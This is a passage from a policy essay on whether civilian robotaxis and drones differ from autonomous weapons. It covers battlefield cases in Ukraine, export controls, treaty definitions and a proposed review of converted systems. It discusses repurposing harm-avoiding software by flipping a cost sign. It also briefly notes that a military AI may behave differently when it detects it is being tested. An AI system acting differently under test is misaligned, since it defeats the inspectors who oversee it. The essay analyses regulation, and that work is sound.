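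Civilian planning software makes a much narrower comparison. The University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* describes software that takes over once a collision is inevitable. It compares all the available manoeuvres and chooses the one with the least serious outcome. Its first rule is to avoid pedestrians, and it then considers relative speed, angle of impact, and the mass and type of vehicle. It does not have to determine whether it may lawfully attack any of the people in front of it.

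### The same estimates with opposite aims

Software that avoids objects and software that pursues them both need to calculate how soon two objects will meet and how close they will come. Time to collision is the gap between the objects divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres from a parked lorry and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds.

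Predicted miss distance is how close two objects will come if neither changes course. Suppose the same car is approaching a cyclist who is 30 metres ahead, 12 metres to the left, and crossing the road at 3 metres per second. If neither reacts, they come closest after about 3.1 seconds, with 2.9 metres between them. Ships' radars have calculated this figure for decades.

A robotaxi brakes or steers to increase the miss distance, while a pursuer tries to reduce it. Pursuit can be peaceful. For example, a camera drone keeps a steady distance from the skier it is filming, and a docking spacecraft gently reduces its distance from the station to zero.

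Software that aims to hit a moving person also has a harder problem than software that aims to avoid one. A car that may have misjudged the gap by a metre can leave more room, but a pursuer can't because it has to reach its target. A cyclist who notices the car will usually help it avoid a crash, whereas a soldier who notices a drone will try to make its prediction wrong.

### What civilian software lacks

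A robotaxi's software has categories such as pedestrian, cyclist and lorry, but none for a medic, a fighter or someone trying to surrender. More training pictures would not necessarily add these categories, because the legal status of a person or object often depends on facts that a camera cannot see, such as whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or families.

Existing weapons have not solved this problem either. The Lieber Institute describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns the appearance of different types of target before a strike and then looks for matches in images from its camera. The features it matches are only proxies for the facts that make something a lawful target. As with the Harpy, people decide beforehand which types of target the army may attack.

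In the Lieber Institute's article, Sari considers three ways such a weapon could handle legal judgements that arise after launch: return the decision to a person, make the judgement itself, or abandon the attack. Abandoning the attack is technically the easiest, but the weapon would have to do so whenever it might harm civilians or their property, which would make it less useful to an army. Moving civilian software from cars to weapons could save some lives, since a weapon needs a detector that reliably recognises pedestrians in order to hold back.

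Civilian designers also rarely expect anyone to deceive their machines. Pedestrians don't try to hide from self-driving cars, and few people jam a delivery drone's satellite signal. Wyatt argues in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that military versions would need data for each task and would have to be far more robust and resistant to interference than civilian systems generally are.

The gap between civilian and military systems has narrowed in coping with jamming. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Russian drone called the V2U can use a commercial computer to navigate without satellites, by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain.

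The remaining difference is the weapon itself, since carmakers and delivery companies don't produce explosives or fuses. But a drone that explodes on impact attacks by flying into its target, so it has no separate weapon to aim and release, and all of its flight software can be civilian.

### Civilian technology on the battlefield

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of which parts transfer between civilian and military use. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into the country and launched from lorries. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* reports that Ukraine used 117 drones and spent 18 months planning. Footage of the controls suggested that the operators were using software from ArduPilot, a free autopilot project popular with hobbyists.

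404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, said he had launched the software from his basement 18 years earlier. The article put the losses from the attack at a third of Russia's long-range bombers, close to Ukraine's claim. American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

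ArduPilot handled the navigation in Operation Spider's Web. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine used AI trained on old Russian aircraft in museums to target the planes' weak spots. But people had chosen the bases and the kind of aircraft long before the raid. The raid is strong evidence that hobbyists' flight software works in a major military operation, but it is no evidence that this software can choose targets.

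*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) gives several more examples. Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones around Betaflight, an open-source flight controller. The Islamic State used commercial drones with open-source software. ROS, a collection of robot software intended for civilian use, now has a military version. Righetti and Boulanin add that openly available work is not always easy to misuse, since even experts may struggle with poorly tested or documented code.

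Tracking software, like flight software before it, is now used in the war. Russia and Ukraine have worked since at least mid-2023 on drones that memorise an image of a target and stay locked on when it moves, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) describes Russia doing this with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists. An operator selects a lorry or locomotive when the Geran, a long-range attack drone, is about a kilometre away from it. The software then steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

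*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rightly distinguishes this kind of final guidance from a decision about what to attack. The operator has picked a particular lorry, and the exception in paragraph 25 leaves out cases of this sort.

Russia appears to have gone further on 6 July 2026, when a drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), operators program such a drone to fly to a particular place, where it picks its final target, such as a propane tank. Investigators found no antennas through which anyone could have steered this drone. They found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and its unencrypted code listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in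 the loop (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

The investigators were Ukrainian, and the wreckage of this drone does not appear in the newspaper's article, so the account depends heavily on one side in the war. Still, the code is much better evidence than the chip because, as DroneXL points out, a chip proves only that the hardware was on board.

DroneXL reports that the drone failed to get around a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. The software had probably selected a propane tank as its target, so it would be misleading to say that it chose to kill these three people. They died partly because the drone was bad at avoiding obstacles, which is a routine task for civilian drones.

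It is also uncertain whether paragraph 25 covers the drone. Russia could argue that its operators had determined a specific group of targets, the tanks at that station. On the chair's explanation, that argument works only if the operators themselves had identified those particular tanks.

Ukraine has been testing similar technology. Drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says a 2024 test gave drones full authority to select and strike targets, but Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Meduza reports that a former Ukrainian defence minister has spoken publicly about tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets.

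Ideas can move from civilian to military use along with the hardware. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of "vulnerability assessment", which has one purpose when applied to people caught in a disaster and another when applied to enemy targets. Similarly, a car uses estimates of crash injuries to protect the people most easily hurt, but the estimates also identify those people and could be used to target them.

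### The "one line of code" claim

The boldest version of the worry about harm-allocation software is that changing one line of code would make it a weapon. The software's cost function includes a penalty for endangering people, and changing a plus sign to a minus would turn that penalty into a reward.

Something like this has happened in drug design. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a program that normally rejected toxic molecules so that it favoured them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not synthesise any of them, and doing so would have been a separate and difficult task.

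Vehicles may need even less alteration. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) imagine an insurgent who disables a driverless car's crash avoidance and uses the car to ram the gates of a military base. They would say the car is being used as an autonomous weapon, not that it is one. The example supports the claim that a small change can make a car dangerous. But the insurgent chose the gates, so the change did not give the car any ability to choose targets.

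Verity Coyle of Amnesty International said in Fortune (2022) that a human operator was still making the targeting decision for loitering munitions, but that this was "easy to remove". The events in Zaporizhzhia suggest that she was right to worry. Unlike a robotaxi, however, a loitering munition already has explosives and sensors for finding targets, so removing a request for approval may be a small edit.

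Reversing the sign in the earlier worked example would achieve little. The car that minimised total harm would switch from manoeuvre A to B, where more than half of the expected harm falls on its own passenger. The car would be dangerously defective, but it would only be choosing the worse of two manoeuvres on its way to the station, not searching for people to harm.

The number of lines of code is a poor measure because most of the missing work lies in data and testing. An army that means to obey the law needs a weapon that performs reliably against an enemy who hides, and some way to direct it away from civilians. Changing a sign in a taxi's planning code contributes almost nothing to either. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can skip much of that work, so the claim is closer to the truth for them. Even for them, the harm-allocation software is the least useful part to take from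 a civilian machine. The battlefield cases all involve flight control, navigation, image recognition or tracking, and none involves a program for dividing risk fairly among road users.

### How export controls treat the parts

Governments already restrict trade in some of these components. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods, and each enforces them through its own laws. The munitions list includes drones "specially designed or modified for military use". The dual-use list covers civilian drones by performance, including those that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 25 knots. Whether the drone can recognise or follow a person makes no difference to that entry.

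Many entries for parts depend on the term "specially designed", which the arrangement does not define in general. American regulations use a two-step test. First, a part is covered if, for example, its development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled level of performance. Second, the part is released if it meets one of several exceptions, including one for parts equivalent to those in ordinary products that are not themselves subject to significant controls. A camera that a manufacturer also puts into consumer drones will often qualify for that exception, even if it works well in a weapon.

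The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states, classifies missiles and drones by range and payload. Its members should only rarely export one that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A less strict category includes drones that can fly 300 km with any payload. Governments set the main threshold in 1987 with nuclear weapons in mind, and it does not fit small attack drones well. A drone that carries 50 kg for 1,000 km falls only into the less strict category. Zaporizhzhia is about 14 km from the front, according to DroneXL, so a drone can reach it with a range far below the 300 km used in both categories.

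The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 has a list based on these and other regimes, but Article 4 adds a catch-all clause for items that are not on it. An exporter needs permission if the authorities say that an item is or may be intended for:

- weapons of mass destruction or missiles that could deliver them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone earlier exported from the EU without permission

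An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The clause can therefore cover a hobbyist's computer that the buyer will build into an attack drone, but only if an official or the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. The broader sanctions against Russia ban the export of many electronic parts, whatever the buyer wants them for.

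The Wassenaar dual-use list and the European regulation generally exempt software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. Users can download ArduPilot without asking anyone, and its developers cannot recall the copies. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that roboticists consider the risk before they publish. Roboticists might release work in stages, give it only to trusted researchers, or leave out some functions. These measures could help with future tools, but they come too late for the autopilots already in use.

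Nvidia's small, cheap computer is not sold in Russia, but Ruberry notes that buyers can get it on resale markets. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian investigators have found the same model in four families of Russian weapons.

Manufacturers' own restrictions have not worked well either. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals data on new Russian recon drone* reports that the Chinese company CUAV Technology announced in October 2022 that it would restrict supplies to both Russia and Ukraine. The next year, Russia presented a drone as Russian-made that was actually a CUAV product sold on AliExpress. CUAV later turned out to have made nearly half the components of another Russian drone, including its autopilot.

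Sometimes the seller is part of the problem. For Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), investigators posed as a Russian military contractor and talked to Harxon, a Chinese maker of satellite navigation antennas. They report that Harxon's antennas reach Russia labelled as agricultural components, which gets around China's ban on selling dual-use goods to military users. Tractors use such antennas, so a customs officer could not tell from the antenna alone that the label was false.

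Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026) describes a Federal Communications Commission proposal to classify the laser sensors on three DJI consumer drone models as military-grade. The proposal would withdraw permission to sell those models in the United States, but it would not control exports. The sensors measure distances to help the drones avoid obstacles, and an attacker could use the same measurements to approach a target. But if manufacturers responded by removing the sensors, their drones would be more likely to hit people below.

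## Regulating by function or by intended use

A rule that keeps a drone's laser sensor off the market because an attacker could use it is a capability test. The regulator does not have to show that DJI built the sensor for attacks or that any customer is planning one. Other rules depend on design, intended use or actual use, and the choice affects how early a rule applies and what evidence officials need. Suppose a government wants to regulate drones that attack people:

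- A design test covers drones that somebody built or converted for attacks. Inspectors look for a release mechanism, a fuse or targeting software.
- An intended-use test covers any drone that its maker or holder means to use in an attack. The evidence is in orders, manuals and messages.
- A capability test covers every drone that is able to attack someone, whatever anybody plans. Inspectors can test-fly it.
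- An actual-use test covers a drone only when someone attacks with it. The evidence is then usually clear, but somebody may already be dead.

A new camera drone could lift a grenade but could not yet drop one, so whether it meets the capability test depends on what counts as an ability.

"Function" is just as ambiguous. It can mean what a machine can do, what it usually does, or what effects it has. A robotaxi can run somebody down, but it nearly always steers around people, and one of its effects is to shift danger between its passenger and a cyclist. A rule about what machines can do might cover the taxi, while a rule about what they usually do would not. A rule about effects would cover it along with ordinary cars and road layouts, since these also change who gets hurt.

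Delegates at the UN talks used "function" to mean both what a system can do and, as in everyday speech, its purpose. According to the UN transcript of the morning of 31 August, Switzerland defended paragraph 25 as a "functional formulation" because it concerned what a system can do. That afternoon China asked for a reference to a system's "primary function", meaning its main purpose.

### What weapons treaties chose

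The CCW's protocols use different tests. The first, from 1980, bans weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A plastic-cased mine may leave such fragments in a wound, but it injures mainly by blast, so governments generally accept that the protocol does not cover it. The wording has caused few disputes, partly because armies had little interest in such weapons.

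The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers regulates weapons by their design. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. Including weapons with several combat functions closes the loophole that "primarily designed" left in the protocol on incendiary weapons. The protocol does not cover blindness as a side effect of lawful laser use, though armies must take feasible precautions against it. A rangefinder that could blind someone therefore remains legal. A test based only on capability would have banned such rangefinders too, which armies would have been very unlikely to accept. The United States cancelled a laser weapon programme in autumn 1995, when the protocol was adopted, and no army is known to have fielded blinding lasers widely since.

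The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is the closest precedent for distinguishing a robotaxi from a weapon. It bans only lasers designed to blind people, even though other lasers may be equally capable of it.

The 1997 mine treaty shows how a design test can go wrong. A 1996 CCW protocol had defined anti-personnel mines as mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The 1997 negotiators dropped "primarily", so a manufacturer could no longer argue that a mine was mainly meant for vehicles. But they kept "designed", and some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires, tilt rods or pressure plates so sensitive that a person can set them off.

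The ICRC, campaigners and many parties to the Mine Ban Treaty regard anti-vehicle mines that a footstep can set off as anti-personnel mines, because they take the way a fuse works as evidence of what it was designed to do. Other parties, including Britain and France, have held that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all. The parties have never settled whether to classify a mine by how its fuse works or by its intended use, and an attempt to regulate anti-vehicle mines under the CCW failed in 2006 for lack of consensus. Using the words "designed to" in a text on autonomous weapons would invite the same argument about software that steers towards people although its maker denies wanting that.

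Negotiators of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions left less room for argument. It covers munitions designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. A munition is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself.

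Inspectors can count and weigh submunitions without knowing their intended use. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions with their own sensors, is exempt.

But the talks on autonomous weapons treat target detection differently. The treaty's negotiators saw a submunition's ability to find a vehicle as a safeguard, since it would otherwise explode wherever it fell. Under paragraph 25, the same ability counts towards making the shell an autonomous weapon, at least when the gunners have chosen only an area and a type of vehicle. Technical criteria are easy to check, but they reflect the danger that worried their drafters. They also bind only the states that join the treaty. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that the parties met in Laos in autumn 2026, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not among them.

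The treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) define weapons by purpose, because the same substances have peaceful uses. Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but not in a bomb. It is not on the treaty's lists of chemicals for routine monitoring, but it still counted as a chemical weapon when international investigators concluded that Syrian forces had dropped it on towns. The definition also covers toxic chemicals not yet invented.

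The chemical treaty's condition about quantities gives its inspectors something to measure besides intentions when they visit factories. The biological treaty has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran the largest known biological weapons programme for more than fifteen years, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. This suggests that how well a purpose test works depends on the inspections that enforce it.

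A 1977 treaty on environmental modification regulates techniques such as weather control by their actual use. It bans hostile use if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The treaty doesn't restrict civilian research, but it also allows governments to develop techniques that they could later use against others.

### Civil laws and their military exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers dual-use products. According to its introductory recitals, a company that sells the same image-recognition program to farmers and to an army must make the program comply, although the army's own use is exempt. The Act also applies when an army lends a battlefield system to a flood rescue, but not when it uses a civilian program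 in war.

A program can therefore come under the Act, or fall outside it, without anyone changing its code. This is convenient for sellers and armies, but the Act does not require anyone to check a civilian system before it is used in war.

The Act applies to robotaxis and most drones only indirectly, because it leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, which legislators are supposed to bring into line with it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, originally due from August 2026, to as late as August 2028, but the proposal did not change the military exclusion.

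The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security if those activities respect international law. Unlike the AI Act, it does not cover dual-use products in detail. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, excludes systems used only for defence or national security. The exclusions have drawn attention at the weapons talks. UNODA's programme for the last session lists an event, with "security exceptions" in its title, at which the peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation, compared the European and Korean laws.

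Older European laws use other tests. The Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, excludes weapons and machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A police robot with an electroshock weapon is therefore excluded because of its design, even though the weapon makes it more dangerous. The EU's aviation safety regulation excludes aircraft only while they are doing military or police work, so it still covers a police drone on other flights. The weapons convention does not cover ordinary policing, but the AI Act may still cover the robot's software.

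### Why regulate by function

When a machine has two functions, a government can get around a rule based on intended use by claiming that the unregulated function is the main one. The 1936 Montreux Convention makes no provision for aircraft carriers to pass through the Turkish straits, and defines a carrier as a ship "designed or adapted primarily" for carrying and operating aircraft at sea. In 1976 the Soviet Union sent the Kiev, a ship some 270 metres long with a flight deck, through the straits and called it a cruiser. Turkey let it pass. The label had some basis, since the Kiev also carried heavy anti-ship missiles.

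Norway made a related point on 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and said that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people, and that soldiers then use that effect for different purposes. Norway thought that if the text covered only systems designed to kill, it would apply only to anti-personnel weapons.

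Israel, by contrast, wanted the words "designed to". It argued that design reflects a weapon's intended use, which is central to reviewing it, and that governments had already accepted such wording in the CCW. The protocols on lasers and incendiary weapons support Israel on the second point, though the one on fragments does not. Israel is also right that design is useful evidence. But Norway objects to making it the only evidence, and the example of the Kiev gives that objection some support.

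A second argument for regulating by function is that machines can pass to new owners. The ICRC says experience with other weapons shows that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57 likewise expresses concern about their spread to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". A rule based only on the factory's design doesn't cover what a later owner does. A capability test can be applied again each time the machine changes, but so can a design test that includes conversions. The argument therefore counts against a badly drafted design test more than against design tests in general.

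Supporters of functional rules also point out that victims suffer equally whatever a machine was for. This is a good reason to take a death caused by a taxi as seriously as one caused by a munition, but it does not mean the same rule would prevent both. For example, better detection of pedestrians makes a taxi less likely to hit them but helps a weapon designed to attack people find its targets.

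The argument from dignity is narrower and stronger. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Stop Killer Robots also objects to this as digital dehumanisation, a term Sri Lanka used on 31 August when it asked for an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that target humans. The campaign told the same session that the agreed elements were a bare minimum because they did not address such weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, after the Review Conference, the campaign criticised the new mandate for delaying a ban on them.

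If using force on someone because of a sensor reading is degrading, it is degrading in a shopping centre as well as on a battlefield. The objection therefore supports a rule that applies to armies and security firms alike. But because it is an objection to using force in this way, it gives no reason to regulate a machine merely because it could hurt someone or because it affects how risk is shared.

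The ICRC combines several tests in its own proposals. It asked governments not to narrow paragraph 25, which depends on capability, and then proposed a ban on the systems within it that are "designed or used" to target people. This is better than using one test both to set the scope of the talks and to decide what to ban, since a wide description does less damage when the prohibitions inside it are narrow.

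### What a functional rule could cost

A capability test can cover far too much. Suppose people own a million consumer drones that could carry a grenade, and they convert 500 of those drones into weapons. Reviewing them all would take a million reviews, or 2,000 for each weapon found. A rule that applied only on conversion would require 500 reviews, but owners planning a crime would not report themselves.

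Defenders of paragraph 25 reply that it is only a description. Pakistan told the group that the paragraph does not prohibit, permit or require anything. Norway added that governments could narrow a broad description later more easily than they could widen a narrow one. Both are right about the paragraph's legal force, but descriptions can matter before they become law. UNODA's programme for September lists an event that Stop Killer Robots held with investors. Investors who want to avoid autonomous weapons need to know which companies make them, and a loose definition could lead them to avoid firms that make cameras or autopilots.

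Several governments worry that regulation could hinder civilian industry. India repeatedly said it wanted the text to protect peaceful uses. China warned that too wide a scope would hold back future technologies, and the African Group did not want the measures to restrict technologies that states lawfully need for security and defence. In its resolution, the General Assembly also recognises that new technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare".

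Turkey made the most specific reservation. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. It also repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey exports armed drones, so the reservation protects its arms manufacturers as well as its civilian ones.

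Industry has no single position. In 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, asked the CCW to protect people from autonomous weapons and acknowledged that others could repurpose their technology. Their letter and the robot makers' 2022 pledge both concerned weapons and their use. Neither group asked governments to restrict the underlying technology, as one would expect from companies that sell it, but promises about use bind only those who make them. After DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, both armies kept flying its drones.

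The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that civilian companies can operate under arms control. Chemical manufacturers helped shape its inspection rules and accept visits from inspectors. But software is harder to inspect than a factory because a company can change it overnight. Turkey's reservation would also make it harder for inspectors to read the code.

Inspectors could avoid that problem by testing a machine's behaviour in simulation instead of reading its code, but they would need some assurance that the machine in service runs the version they tested. INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues among states with military AI, said at the August session that tests of military AI agents should allow for the possibility that a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Purpose is no easier to verify, since the relevant documents are often secret. Physical features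 such as weight, range and a weapon mount are the easiest to check, so a workable rule would rely on them where possible.

Some of these objections are about the forum. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that choosing the CCW group focuses the discussion on a subset of the rules of IHL. They also think states may be missing a chance to connect these talks with wider ones on military AI. Britain told the August session that the CCW was the right forum because it brings together diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise. That is a fair claim for weapons, but this expertise does not cover how a taxi should brake. Vehicle regulators at the UN Economic Commission for Europe know far more about that and have already adopted rules.

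The forum's limited scope creates gaps. France said that leaving a system out of the characterization creates no legal void, because international humanitarian law still applies to its use. That is true in war, but this law does not cover a police robot used in peacetime.

Moving to another forum would not necessarily change the test. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the states ready to negotiate based on the group's text. Blanchard and Goussac recommend that states build on that text whichever forum they choose. Capability is therefore likely to remain the starting point, and any treatment of civilian machines will have to be compatible with it.

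### Five machines under four tests

The table shows whether each machine would fall under a rule about systems that direct lethal force at a target without an operator. Capability means what the machine can do with its current equipment and software.

| | Design | Intended use | Capability | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | no | no | no, unless any machine able to kill someone it has detected counts | no |
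| Delivery drone choosing a landing spot | no | no | no, with the same exception | no |
| Unarmed patrol robot | no | no | no | no |
| Patrol robot with an electroshock weapon and an automatic mode | yes, if its makers should expect deaths | only if its owner plans to use automatic mode | yes, if normal use can be expected to cause deaths | only when it fires by itself |
| Consumer drone with explosives and tracking software | not as sold; yes after conversion | yes | yes, after conversion | from its first autonomous attack |

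The robotaxi and the delivery drone fall outside the rule under all four tests, as long as "capability" is tied to a weapon and a target. Choosing a capability test for weapons therefore does not by itself bring civilian transport under the rule. If drafters shortened the wording to "able to cause loss of life", the rule would cover both vehicles.

The tests differ most on the electroshock robot. If its owner keeps it in manual mode, it doesn't count as an autonomous weapon under the tests based on intended and actual use, yet somebody could switch it to automatic in a second. Capability is the better test here because the danger is already present. For the consumer drone, the tests differ mostly on timing. A review when the drone is converted would take place once the evidence is visible but before the harm has happened.

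### A layered arrangement

Governments could apply weapons law to systems that direct force at a person or object, and safety law to systems that only distribute risk while doing something else, such as carrying passengers. They would also specify when a system moves from one category to the other, and any such change would trigger a review.

UN vehicle rules, European drone rules and German traffic law already provide much of the safety layer, although regulators would still need to look at injuries group by group. They can do this without classifying civilian vehicles such as taxis as weapons.

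The conversion rule would be mostly new. A review could become compulsory when somebody:

- fits a weapon to the machine, or a mount or release mechanism for one
- changes the software so that hitting a person or object counts as success
- acquires the machine for an armed force in order to attack with it
- connects it to a network that selects targets for weapons

Ordinary tracking, such as a drone following and filming a skier, would not trigger a review. A delivery drone that an army had reprogrammed to descend on enemy positions would trigger one, as would a driverless vehicle programmed to run soldiers over.

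The AI Act offers a useful model for assigning responsibility. If a company changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes over the original provider's duties. A conversion rule could likewise place the duty on whoever arms a drone rather than on the factory that sold it as a camera. This would address much of the concern about civilian industry. The factory would still be responsible for what it knew, and export controls could cover sales to buyers whose plans were obvious.

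The number of reviews need not be large either. If a brigade converts 3,000 identical drones in the same way, the army has to review the design only once, unless it later changes what the drones do. Armed forces bound by Article 36 already have to do most of this under their duty to review new weapons. A conversion rule would add a clear starting point for reviews and extend the duty to states that agreed to the rule but have not joined the protocol.

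Separating directed force from distributed risk partly brings purpose back, since force is directed only if someone wants to hit something. But testers can check for this in the machine by removing the person from a simulated crash and seeing whether the machine behaves differently. A robotaxi found to hit pedestrians to slow itself down would be directing force at people, but arms inspectors would have nothing useful to add. The vehicle authority should refuse to approve it.

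A machine could also go unregulated if two authorities each left it to the other. The European machinery rules, for example, leave armed police robots to another authority. Legislators could prevent this by keeping a machine under safety law until another authority had taken responsibility for it. For police machines, that authority would have to apply the human rights rules on the use of force, which the CCW does not cover.

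A conversion rule would do least against people who convert drones in secret. An armed group will not submit its work for review, and a software change is not visible from outside the drone. Criminal law can punish an attack, and a ban on possessing armed drones would let police act before one, but only if they found the drone. State secrecy is a related weakness, since an army could carry out every required review and publish none of them.

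Any government could adopt a conversion rule in national law without consensus in Geneva, and vehicle and aviation authorities could require manufacturers to report known conversions. The expert group could add a review of converted civilian systems to the instrument it is to develop in 2027 and 2028. Turkey's reservation about research would not prevent this, since the duty would begin when somebody turned a product into a weapon. Its refusal to share source code would be a bigger obstacle if other countries wanted to check the result.
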